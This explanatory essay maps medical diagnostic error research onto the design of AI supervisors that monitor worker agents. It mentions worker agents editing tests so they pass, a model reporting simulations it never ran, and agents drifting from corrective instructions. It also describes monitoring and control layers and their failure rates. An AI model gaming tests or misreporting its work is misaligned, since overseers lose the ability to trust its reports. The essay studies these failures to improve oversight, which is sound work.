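# Diagnostic errors in medicine and the design of AI supervisors that explain anomalies

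## Diagnosis in medicine and supervision in AI agents

Diagnosis means inferring the condition that explains what can be observed about a patient. A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that clinicians miss, get wrong or reach too late. Doctors and psychologists have studied such errors for decades, and their findings are now relevant to AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. In many agents, a *worker* does the task, and a *supervisor*, usually another language model, reads the worker's record, looks for anomalies and tries to explain them before deciding what to do. This resembles diagnosis, so supervisors may make the same kinds of errors as doctors, and the same remedies may help. *Model Medicine* (2026) goes further and proposes a clinical discipline for AI systems, with its own symptoms, classified conditions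 and treatments.

### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a primer for clinicians, describes diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and re-evaluate that diagnosis as more information comes in. They form their first hypotheses early, often from a rule of thumb. They expand these into a *differential diagnosis*, the list of explanations still under consideration, and use it to choose tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct. They often begin treatment before the diagnosis is settled.

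*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013), written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), analyses a case in which the loop works and then fails. A previously healthy man of 44 came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. The trouble with words was a warning sign that added stroke, seizure, a tumour and other structural damage to the possible diagnoses. That justified a scan, even though most new headaches at that age are benign, migraine can disturb language, and his neurological examination was normal. The scans showed masses in the frontal and parietal regions of the brain, which suggested cancer or infection, but a biopsy found evidence of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting specialists in infectious disease, rheumatology and neurology, the team provisionally diagnosed vasculitis of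 the central nervous system. They gave him steroids and an immune-suppressing drug, his symptoms improved, and he went home.

Up to this point, Newman-Toker finds little to fault beyond a redundant CT scan. Vasculitis accounted for all the recent symptoms, and because it can cause strokes, it was reasonable to start treatment before the diagnosis was certain.

Over the next month the man felt well, but repeated MRI scans showed the lesions growing. His doctors tapered the steroids because he felt better, and a further scan showed more growth. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand speech, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, a highly lethal brain tumour. He declined quickly after surgery and chemotherapy. The team had ordered the right follow-up scans but had not revised the diagnosis in response to the results.

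### Five error patterns in one case

*Premature closure* means accepting an explanation before adequately checking it. According to Newman-Toker, this happened after treatment began, when the man improved and the team considered the diagnosis of vasculitis settled.

*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards. Here, the first biopsy outweighed a series of scans that pointed the other way. Anchoring is easy to confuse with ending the search too early, but a doctor can anchor while still looking, as these doctors did when they kept ordering MRIs.

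Newman-Toker names only those two, and the other three have to be inferred from the facts. *Confirmation bias* means seeking or favouring evidence for the explanation one already holds. The team seems to have counted the response to steroids as evidence for vasculitis. But steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them, so the improvement did almost nothing to distinguish the two diagnoses, whereas the growth of the lesions would have.

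*Search satisficing* means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation, so that further causes go unnoticed. The biopsy supplied an explanation, and nobody sampled the tissue again until the man collapsed. His case fits the term less closely, because the textbook example is missing a second problem after finding the first, such as a second fracture on an X-ray, and he may have had only one disease.

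*Diagnostic momentum* occurs when a tentative label comes to be accepted as fact as it passes from one person or system to the next. In this case, the diagnosis was provisional at discharge. During the outpatient visits, the clinicians came to regard it as certain and the chart recorded it that way, although no new evidence supported it. The pathologist's doubts had never properly reached the treating team.

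These labels are less distinct than their definitions suggest. PSNet's *Diagnostic Errors* (2019), an AHRQ primer, lists anchoring and premature closure as a single item. In *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) note that the medical literature names more than a hundred such biases, and they argue that some of the underlying shortcuts are reliable in the right setting. Their argument is part of a wider dispute over whether "bias" is the right word. Hindsight may also affect how people label this case, because they already know about the tumour.

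Dual-process theory, a popular explanation of such errors, divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (Type 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (Type 2). A doctor uses Type 1 thinking to recognise a disease at a glance and Type 2 to write out the evidence for and against each candidate. According to UCSF CODEX's primer, both kinds err, and slow reasoning can overload working memory, so deliberating does not always prevent mistakes. The mistaken vasculitis diagnosis, for example, came from a biopsy and three specialist consultations.

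### Object level and meta level

Slower thinking can replace a poor first answer only after the answer is recognized as poor. Psychologists call this noticing and correcting *metacognition*. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) traces much of the current AI work on it to a two-level scheme from the study of human memory.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an *object level*, which does the work, and a *meta level*, which holds a model of the object level. The meta level updates this model through *monitoring* and uses *control* to start, continue or stop activity at the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. For a student preparing for an examination, the feeling of having learned an item is monitoring, and putting the book down is control. Control can only be as good as the monitoring it relies on. In one of their experiments,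 people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled 49% of the items.

Their framework also covers a system that has monitoring without control, or control without monitoring. A spy who learns everything but can't act on it is an example of the first. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes monitoring without control as a failure of language-model agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports this failure in 82.5% of the analyses by agents that do scientific research. In these cases, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported the unrevised conclusion.

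Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data that need explaining, much as one might study a telescope to learn where it distorts instead of assuming, as early astronomers did, that the view through it is accurate. A supervisor that reads a worker's stated reasons should treat them the same way.

### A reflective oversight layer, step by step

In an agent system, the meta level can be a separate piece of software. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Brodsky uses "reflective oversight" for the top layer of SOFAI, an IBM design. That layer determines whether a quick answer is good enough or a slower solver should take over. More generally, a *reflective oversight layer* is the part of an agent system that contains the supervisor and reasons about the workers' behaviour rather than the task.

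Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, give an unusually explicit example, also from IBM. Their layer receives a stream of events: messages between agents, tool calls with their outcomes, and records of each model's execution. From these it computes running metrics, such as how far an agent is repeating itself or what share of the calls to a given tool fail. At regular checks, a detector for each type of failure applies a rule to the metrics and returns 1 (failure) or 0. A single alarm is not enough. If $d^{(k)}$ is the detector's output at check $k$, the alarm goes forward only when

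$$S^{(k)} = d^{(k)} \cdot d^{(k-1)} \cdots d^{(k-r+1)} = 1,$$

that is, when the detector has fired at $r$ checks in a row. A larger $r$ filters out passing glitches but delays any help.

A language model forms a diagnosis only after an alarm. It reads the alarm, the recent interactions, the tool results and the metrics, then describes the failure pattern, the evidence for it and the agents or tools likely to be involved. Chintada and colleagues call this output an interpretation, "not a definitive root-cause determination". Another component decides whether to intervene, on which agent or tool, with what remedy, and whether to allow a retry. The worker receives the remedy as text in its next prompt, such as an instruction to avoid a failing route, use another tool, recover missing context or stop retrying.

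Chintada and colleagues tested the design with two small models. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, the detectors caught every failed run, but with one of the models they also flagged 73% of the healthy runs. Precision, the share of flagged runs that had really failed, was 83%. These figures imply that about 78% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been nearly as precise. About one diagnosis in six would start from a worker with nothing wrong. Even so, task completion improved by up to ten percentage points in the configurations they tried.

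Designers differ over what should trigger the supervisor. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, check each step that a coding agent proposes against fixed rules before it runs. Some violations, such as submitting a patch without validating it, block the step; milder ones let it proceed with advice attached. A language model supplies tailored advice only after a step breaks a rule. They separate diagnosis from advice because, they argue, a model told to do both has an incentive to find a problem. Their results support this separation. When they dropped the rules and consulted the advisor every five steps, each worker model failed between 11 and 17 tasks that it had solved unaided; with the rules, each failed between 2 and 7 such tasks.

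Other supervisors act after the agent has finished its work. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents after a session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, describe SAMI, an agent that introduces online students to one another. A user's complaint triggers SAMI's upper layer, which looks for the faulty step, corrects the stored facts and explains the repair. In 20 test cases, its explanations of the repair were all correct and complete, but it located the fault correctly in only 15, so a clear explanation of a repair evidently does not guarantee that the diagnosis was right.

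### Where the two tasks match

| Medicine | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Patient | Worker |
| Symptoms and signs | Anomaly: an observation that does not fit what the system was expected to do |
| History in the patient's own words | The worker's own account of what it did and why |
| Chart | Trace: the stored record of reasoning, actions and tool results |
| Scan or laboratory test | Tool call by the supervisor, such as opening a file or running a program |
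| Treatment | Guidance, a blocked action or a corrected rerun |
| Handover between doctors | Summary that one agent passes to the next |

An anomaly can look like good news, as when a coding agent's test-pass rate jumps overnight. The agent's supervisor has to work out whether the agent fixed the code, changed the tests, or benefited from something outside its control.

The closest parallel is probably that an agent's visible error is like a symptom and the original fault is like the disease. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives an example in which a changed data format in one agent makes a second agent's tool call fail, and then a third agent's check. Detection flags all three, and diagnosis has to identify the first. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the earliest violation and the final failure in 78 failed runs on simulated banking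 tasks where the agent had violated a required step. The median distance was four required steps, and in 62 of the runs the cause lay at an earlier step than the failure.

In one task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent left the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit failed and the account could not be closed. When it tried to repair its own run, it attributed the failure to the account information and repeated the call without the amount.

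Like patients, AI agents may not stick to the treatment they are given. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a diagnosis at the start of a rerun and tracked how long they followed its instructions. Nearly all complied at first, but by the fifth tool call 71% had not yet broken an instruction, and by the thirteenth fewer than half had not.

A supervisor can also repeat the mistake with the steroids by treating a worker's success after a correction as proof of the diagnosis, when the worker might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

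### Where the comparison could break

Here, though, a supervisor may have a remedy that no doctor has. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a failed run to its exact state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same worker continue five times. They then do the same with the worker's original action, as a placebo, and subtract:

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}.$$

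Doctors could not go back to the day the man with the brain masses was discharged and see what would have happened without steroids. But when an AI agent's run can be replayed with one condition changed, a supervisor that has anchored on a wrong explanation can discover the error quickly, provided it runs the replay.

Replay is not always possible. Canale and Soulis use a simulated retail back office that behaves identically every time, and they verify that each restored observation matches the original byte for byte. Outside a simulation, an agent cannot unsend an e-mail. Liu and colleagues found that two runs of the same coding task had often diverged somewhat before the supervisor intervened, so a single successful rerun is weak evidence that the intervention helped.

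An AI supervisor also has a fuller record than a doctor. A trace can hold every action and tool result, whereas the doctors in the AHRQ case did not even know how uncertain the pathologist was. How much this helps depends on when the supervisor reads the trace. Canale and Soulis compared models that read a complete run, knowing it had failed, with models that watched a run unfold without knowing how it would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining finished failures and the weakest of five at preventing them live, with a gap of 14.5 percentage points on the same runs. A supervisor therefore has much less of an advantage over a doctor when it monitors a live run than when it reviews a finished one.

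Unlike a hospital, which cannot duplicate its neurologist, an operator can run many copies of a supervisor and give each one the raw trace without anyone's provisional label. In principle, this is a good defence against diagnostic momentum. But the copies share their training and probably their blind spots, so agreement among ten copies should count for less than agreement among ten doctors.

The supervisor may even be the same model as the worker. Liu and colleagues paired every worker with a stronger advisor because they assumed an equal one could offer nothing the worker could not work out itself. They did not test this assumption, and it seems too strong, because a colleague of equal skill who comes to a case fresh can still catch a slip. A more serious worry is that an explanation that seemed plausible to the worker will also seem plausible to a supervisor running the same model. The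 worker's account of what happened, which corresponds to a patient's history, is also less reliable. A patient with a failing kidney can usually describe the pain well enough, since the kidney isn't involved in describing it, but a worker's account comes from the same model whose reasoning may have gone wrong.

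## What a sound explanation of an anomaly requires

A well-reasoned diagnosis can still be wrong. The doctors who diagnosed vasculitis in a man with a brain tumour were probably wrong from the start, but their reasoning was sound until the scans began to contradict them. Telling bad reasoning from bad luck requires a standard for what a person or machine should conclude from the evidence available at the time. Probability theory provides most of that standard, and a logical theory of diagnosis helps when several things have gone wrong at once.

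### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after a new finding. Start with the probability the explanation had before the finding (the *prior*). Multiply it by the probability of seeing that finding if the explanation were true (the *likelihood*). Do this for every explanation, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the *posteriors*. For an explanation $h$ and a finding $e$,

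$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

A finding that is equally likely under every explanation does not change how probable each one is. The man's improvement on steroids was nearly such a finding.

When findings arrive one after another, the posterior after each becomes the prior for the next. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, write the result after $k$ findings as a product:

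$$P(h \mid e_1, \dots, e_k) \propto P(h) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(e_i \mid h).$$

The product form assumes that the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that if we knew which explanation was true, learning one finding would not help us predict another.

### The coding agent's test results

Suppose the coding agent's test-pass rate jumps overnight and its supervisor considers three explanations: the agent really fixed the code, test data leaked into material the agent could read, or the agent edited the tests. The supervisor has two findings, the agent's report that it fixed a bug and a file history showing that the test files changed. The numbers below are invented.

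| | Genuine fix | Leaked test data | Worker edited the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the worker's report | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Posterior after the report | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Likelihood of changed test files | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Posterior after both findings | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The report only modestly supports the "genuine fix" explanation, because a worker that had edited the tests would often report a fix too. The file history then reverses the ranking of the explanations.

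A supervisor could estimate the priors from how often each explanation turned out to be true in earlier runs, but it will seldom know them well. Doctors have the same problem because the prevalence of a disease varies between settings and groups of patients, as Willis (2026) points out in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*. Here the conclusion does not depend much on the priors, because the two findings together favour edited tests over a genuine fix by 13.5 to 1. Edited tests remain the more probable explanation unless genuine fixes are more than 13.5 times as common as edited tests to begin with.

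### Order should not matter

If the supervisor opens the file history first, "edited the tests" rises to 0.82 and "genuine fix" drops to 0.11. The worker's report then moves them to 0.81 and 0.15, the same values as before. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so a supervisor whose conclusion changes with the order of the findings has made a mistake, such as anchoring on the first one. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, applies this standard to an experiment on medical students, arguing that a striking but misleading detail in a case rightly makes the rival diagnosis more probable, but that the detail's position in the case should make no difference.

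This gives an easy test for an AI supervisor, which can read the same evidence many times in shuffled order with no memory of earlier readings. The shuffling must not change what the evidence means. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) lists chronology among the cases where reordering changes the task itself. Whether the test files changed before or after the pass rate jumped is itself evidence, so the shuffle should keep the timestamps and vary only the reading order.

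The order in which evidence arrives affects some language models. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The Gaussian process always ended in the same state when given the same measurements in a different order, but the language model did not. Training can help. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), changing the order of the evidence did not affect models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant.

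In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect by showing models a biological hypothesis and a series of real experimental results, then asking for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Of the versions they had trained for the task, the one with the most accurate forecasts also had the largest bias towards early evidence, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26. That could change the conclusion in a close case, but it is small compared with the factor of 18 in the example, where the file history is 18 times as likely under edited tests as under a genuine fix. Letting a model reason before it answered roughly halved a bias of that size.

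A supervisor that ignored all evidence would pass the order test, so passing it is not enough. A supervisor can also treat every finding as stronger than it is. Nearly all the models that Igoe and colleagues tested did this, and the worst, a small open model answering without reasoning, updated about eight times as much as the outcomes justified.

Filbry and colleagues compared models' answers with the exact result of Bayes' rule. The models they tested broke the rule within a few findings when answering without reasoning, but with reasoning they came very close to the exact answer on puzzles about invented proteins. On harder puzzles that need a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported the output of simulations it had never run. When allowed to execute code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the exact method. A supervisor should therefore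 probably do its Bayesian calculations in code. However, the protein puzzles gave the likelihoods, which a supervisor has to estimate for itself.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents copy text constantly. Suppose the worker's report of a bug fix appears in the log, and a summary of the log repeats it. A supervisor that treats the two as separate findings will multiply by the same likelihoods twice:

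$$0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5, \qquad 0.1875 \times 0.4 = 0.075, \qquad 0.1875 \times 0.6 = 0.1125.$$

After rescaling, "genuine fix" is at 0.73. If the supervisor stops investigating once an explanation reaches 0.70, it will stop here without opening the file history. A third copy would raise the figure to 0.80.

The summary breaks the independence condition. Once the supervisor has read the log, it can predict what the summary will contain whichever explanation is true. The summary's likelihood, given the log, is therefore about 1 in all three columns, and the probability of "genuine fix" should stay at 0.625. In general, when two findings are related, the likelihood of the second should be conditioned on the first, as $P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$.

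Diagnostic momentum works in much the same way, since each repetition of a label in a chart can look like another doctor's agreement. Double counting does harm mainly by ending the search for evidence, because later evidence can often correct the error. If the supervisor had opened the file history even after counting the report twice, it would still have assigned a probability of 0.78 to edited tests.

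### When to stop looking

Every search has to end, and the sensible place is where the next test costs more than it is worth. A test is worth something only if its result could change what the supervisor does. If the supervisor accepts "genuine fix" after reading the worker's report, it will be wrong with probability 0.375. Suppose it opens the file history first. With probability 0.21 it finds changed tests and switches to "edited the tests". Otherwise it finds no change, and "genuine fix" rises to 0.75. Averaged over both results, the chance of being wrong falls to 0.2375. If $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong explanation and $c$ is the cost of the test, the supervisor should look when

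$$(0.375 - 0.2375)\,L > c.$$

If opening the file history takes a minute, it is worth doing whenever a wrong explanation would waste more than about seven minutes.

Now suppose that earlier evidence had already put the probability of "genuine fix" at 0.97 and split the rest equally between the other two explanations. Finding a changed test file would lower that probability only to 0.77. If all wrong explanations are equally bad, neither result of checking the file would change the decision, so the supervisor should stop. It will still be wrong in 3% of such cases. Those errors are premature closure only if the supervisor skipped a test worth running, though someone who reviews only the errors may apply that label to all of them. If approving tampered tests would be much worse than rechecking a genuine fix, the same 3% could justify another check.

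A fixed threshold is a rough substitute for this calculation. de Kleer and Williams (1987) built a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, they suggest stopping when one candidate approaches a probability such as 0.9, and raising that figure when a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. A threshold makes the order of the evidence matter again. With a threshold of 0.60, a supervisor that read the worker's report first would accept the fix as the explanation, while one that opened the file history first would accept edited tests. Both would have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they would have stopped after seeing different evidence.

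To choose the next test, de Kleer and Williams use entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the candidates:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. In Willis's example, a finding that raises the probability of one to 0.70 and lowers the others to 0.10 each reduces the entropy by 0.64 bits, to 1.36. For the coding agent, the entropy after the worker's report is 1.33 bits, and opening the file history should reduce it by 0.42 bits on average. De Kleer and Williams's program picks the measurement that leaves the lowest expected entropy. It looks only one step ahead because evaluating every possible sequence of tests would take too long.

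More tests do not necessarily narrow a diagnosis. Willis describes a woman with a six-month cough whose X-ray, blood tests and trial treatments had not helped to identify the cause. One question about when the cough varied revealed that exercise and cold air made it worse, which pointed to asthma. Language models may also need help choosing tests. When Igoe and colleagues simply asked models which experiment to look at next, the best choices yielded an average of 0.062 bits of information, compared with 0.023 for random choices. A procedure that explicitly calculated the expected gain using their trained model's probabilities reached 0.155 bits.

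### More than one fault

Even a careful search can stop at the wrong answer. De Kleer and Williams give an example with three multipliers feeding two adders. Each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12. The second multiplier and second adder are both broken. The multiplier outputs 4, and the adder adds 2 too much, so the adder's output looks correct. After three measurements, the program assigns a probability of 0.942 to a single fault in the first adder, which is working, and less than 0.01 to the true pair of faults. A threshold of 0.9 would end the search there. Measuring the second multiplier rules out the single fault, and one further measurement raises the probability of the true pair to 0.970. The program's arithmetic was correct, but it assumed that each part fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, which makes two simultaneous faults very unlikely until the evidence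 rules out a single fault.

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) shows how to find every combination of faults that could explain a set of observations. The theory starts from a description of how the components behave when they work. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components that could be the only faulty ones, meaning that no smaller set within it could be. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one component with every conflict set.

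Suppose worker A looks up product prices, worker C looks up shipping charges, and both pass their figures through the same currency converter, B. The product total comes out wrong, so A and B cannot both be working correctly. The shipping charge is wrong too, so B and C cannot both be working correctly. The conflict sets are $\{A,B\}$ and $\{B,C\}$.

The set $\{B\}$ overlaps with both conflicts, so a broken converter is one diagnosis. A diagnosis without B needs A to cover the first conflict and C to cover the second, which gives $\{A,C\}$. These are the only two diagnoses, because any other set that covers both conflicts, such as $\{A,B\}$, includes an unnecessary component and so is not minimal.

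A supervisor that stops at $\{B\}$ is search satisficing. It has an explanation for everything it has seen, but it may replace a working converter and leave both lookups broken. Keeping only the diagnosis with the fewest faults leads to the same mistake, and Reiter criticises an early model of medical diagnosis for this restriction. The supervisor could easily distinguish the two diagnoses here by giving the converter an amount whose correct conversion is known.

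Whether that test is worth running depends on the probabilities, which Reiter's theory leaves out. If each component fails 1% of the time and independently, $\{B\}$ is 99 times as probable as $\{A,C\}$, and stopping without the test may be reasonable. But if A and C run the same model, so that when one fails the other fails half the time, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1. De Kleer and Williams concede in a later paper, *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, that the independence assumption is sometimes unfounded. It looks especially doubtful for workers that share a model.

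Minimal diagnoses can also understate the damage, since A may be broken as well as B. Adding components to a minimal diagnosis does not reliably recover such cases. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) points out that the larger set is not always a possible diagnosis. New evidence can also rule out every diagnosis on the list. In the circuit with the multipliers, the two adders' outputs alone allow four diagnoses, each with one or two faults. Reiter shows that if the second multiplier's output is then found to be 5, none of the four remains possible, and the new evidence allows four others, each with three faults.

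### Explanations missing from the list

Reiter's theory needs a complete list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail. It cannot handle an accidental connection between two wires, for example, because the connection is not on the list. The same problem would arise if two workers overwrote each other's files through a folder nobody thought to include. The theory also deals mainly with systems that do not change over time. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends it to other kinds of system, but there may then be infinitely many hypotheses to search.

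Bayes' rule makes a gap in the list of explanations harder to notice, because the posterior probabilities add up to one however bad the list is. Suppose an automatic formatting tool rewrote the test files overnight, and the test runner now skips them and counts them as passes. If the list omits this possibility, the supervisor would find the changed test files, do the arithmetic correctly, and still wrongly assign a probability of 0.81 to the worker having edited them.

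De Kleer and Williams's remedy is to give every component an "unknown" mode, which makes no predictions and treats all possible results as equally likely. The supervisor can similarly reserve a prior of 0.10 for "something else", under which each finding has a likelihood of 0.5, and scale the other priors down to match. After both findings, the probability of "something else" has grown to 0.17, and "edited the tests" reaches only 0.67. That is below the threshold of 0.70, so the supervisor keeps looking.

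The 0.10 is a guess, and the theory gives no way to calculate the right figure. But the unknown explanation becomes more probable whenever the named ones predict the findings badly, and a new hypothesis may then be more useful than another test to distinguish the old ones. Willis describes such a case, in which a feverish child had a rash that looked viral, but also mottled skin and slow blood flow in the legs, which fitted a harmless virus badly. Such signs can prompt a doctor to add diagnoses to the original list.

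## Case reviews, patient records and surveys of diagnostic error

Bayes' rule gives a standard for sound diagnosis. To find out how often and why doctors fall short of it, researchers have mostly reviewed the records of patients whose illness has already run its course. The great strength of this evidence is that it comes from real hospital patients. Its main weakness is that reviewers usually know how a case ended when they judge the doctor's reasoning.

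Researchers also disagree about what to count. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, list five definitions in wide use. One from 2005 covers any diagnosis that was delayed, wrong or missed, judged by later information. A more recent one counts only missed opportunities, where the evidence available at the time would have allowed a correct or timely diagnosis. Another also includes correct diagnoses that doctors never told the patient.

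For the man with the brain tumour, the error began with the diagnosis of vasculitis under the 2005 definition. If only missed opportunities count, which is closer to the Bayesian standard, it probably began with the follow-up scans.

### Three reviews of patient records

The 2005 definition comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, in which Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) studied 100 errors. They found their cases through hospital quality reviews, doctors' voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the patients were injured, and 33 of those died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and sorted the causes into "no fault" (such as a disease with unusual symptoms), system-related (such as poor communication) and cognitive.

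Seven cases involved no fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. System problems contributed to 65 cases and cognitive problems to 74, so 46 cases must have involved both. Premature closure was the single most common cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

Because the study included only known failures, it cannot show how often diagnoses fail or that premature closure causes them to fail. Doctors often stop considering alternatives once they have a diagnosis, but nobody reviews the cases in which that diagnosis is right. Attributing errors to premature closure would require knowing how much more common it is among wrong diagnoses than among right ones.

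A much larger study, by Auerbach and colleagues (2024), does give an error rate. They drew a random sample of 2,428 adults who had died in hospital or been moved to intensive care at 29 US academic medical centres in 2019. Two trained clinicians read each record, looking for a missed or delayed diagnosis and for faults in the diagnostic process. The clinicians found an error in 23% of the patients and judged that errors had contributed to harm in 18% of all patients and to death in 6.6% of those who died. Ahmed and Niven, in *Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, note that sepsis was the diagnosis most associated with error.

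Auerbach and colleagues could compare patients with and without errors, which the 2005 review could not. They estimated that eliminating problems in assessing the patient would prevent about 21% of errors, and that eliminating problems in ordering and interpreting tests would prevent about 20%. But these estimates assume that the problems cause the errors, and the same two people identified both. A reviewer who has decided that a diagnosis was missed will probably look harder for a problem that explains it.

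According to *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients Under Investigation* (2023), a related study by the same group, the reviewers practised on at least five standard cases with experts and then on ten more until their decisions were consistent. An expert also reread every tenth real case. Training like this makes reviewers agree with one another, but they still know that the patient died or went to intensive care.

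Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of patients admitted to the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They read the records in random order until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error. Of the 347 patients they reviewed, 52 (15%) had experienced an error, and 43 of those 52 (83%) were harmed by it. Five patients suffered major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event, and eight suffered minor harm, such as inconvenience.

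They defined an error as a missed opportunity for a correct and timely diagnosis. Two internists separately rated each record with the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a questionnaire whose first twelve items direct the reader's attention to parts of the diagnostic process. Only the thirteenth, an overall impression on a scale of 1 to 7, determines whether there was an error. For each error, the internists marked every point of failure on a standard list covering the process from the patient's first access to care to follow-up. They marked nearly seven failures per error, most often a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis (77% of the patients with errors), ordering the necessary tests (60%) and following up an important finding from the physical examination (58%). In half of these patients, the doctors had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

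The 15% is uncertain because the two internists often disagreed about which records contained errors. They agreed on 86% of the records, but mostly on those where neither found an error. Both independently recognised an error in only 18 patients. They differed on another 48, and 32 of those were classed as errors after discussion with senior colleagues. Counting only the 18 would give a rate of 5%, and adding all 48 would give 19%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.43. A US study of medical inpatients that used similar methods found errors in 7%, and Marx and colleagues suggest that their broader definition explains part of the difference.

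One of their cases shows how hard the judgement can be. A patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test also raised the possibility of a clot in the lungs, but the patient's iodine allergy ruled out the scan normally used to check for one. When the patient's blood pressure fell that night, the doctors suspected a clot. The next morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin. The reviewers concluded that the doctors had, among other failures, misread the physical signs and given too much weight to a competing diagnosis. The reviewers may well be right, but the blisters stand out much more to someone who knows about the surgery.

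### What doctors say about their own mistakes

Charts seldom record what a doctor was thinking, so some researchers ask doctors directly. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, asked clinicians to describe three diagnostic errors each and their causes. They received 669 cases from 310 clinicians and kept 583. Such surveys reveal errors that no hospital has logged, but only those the doctor eventually discovered.

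Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians about their most memorable error and gave them a list of ten biases. The physicians chose an average of 3.1 biases per case, with anchoring in 60% of cases and premature closure in 58.5%. They filled in the form just before a workshop on clinical reasoning. The typical physician was 45 and the typical error dated from about four years after medical school, so many were probably reconstructing their thoughts from more than a decade earlier.

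The *cognitive autopsy* is meant to capture a doctor's thoughts in more detail and while they are fresher. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (Croskerry and Campbell, 2021) applied it to 30 serious diagnostic failures in emergency medicine. The doctor in each case reviewed it in depth, with guided reflection on what they had noticed, thought and decided. The investigators also collected the views of other staff and recorded conditions such as fatigue, then matched the doctor's behaviour to published definitions of biases.

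They identified biases on 168 occasions, between five and six per case. Anchoring was the most common, in 16 cases, and confirmation bias, diagnostic momentum and premature closure each appeared in ten. Anchoring usually appeared first or second in a case and confirmation bias about fifth. They infer from this order that one bias tends to lead to others. But anchoring by definition concerns early information, and confirmation bias requires an explanation to confirm, so the definitions alone would produce much of this order.

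Croskerry and Campbell found a definite lack of knowledge in only five cases and concluded that faulty thinking matters far more than missing knowledge. But Norman and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research and found that how far biases contribute to diagnostic errors "is not well established". How often gaps in knowledge are blamed also seems to depend on who is asked. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 doctors in training analysed their own cases, and 11 named a gap in knowledge as a contributing factor.

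Much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the most common failure in the Swiss records, which was that doctors considered the correct diagnosis too late or not at all. The doctor may never have learned that the disease can look this way, or may have known it well but settled on another diagnosis. The chart looks the same in both cases. An interview can help to separate them, although a doctor who has since read about the disease may overestimate how much they knew at the time.

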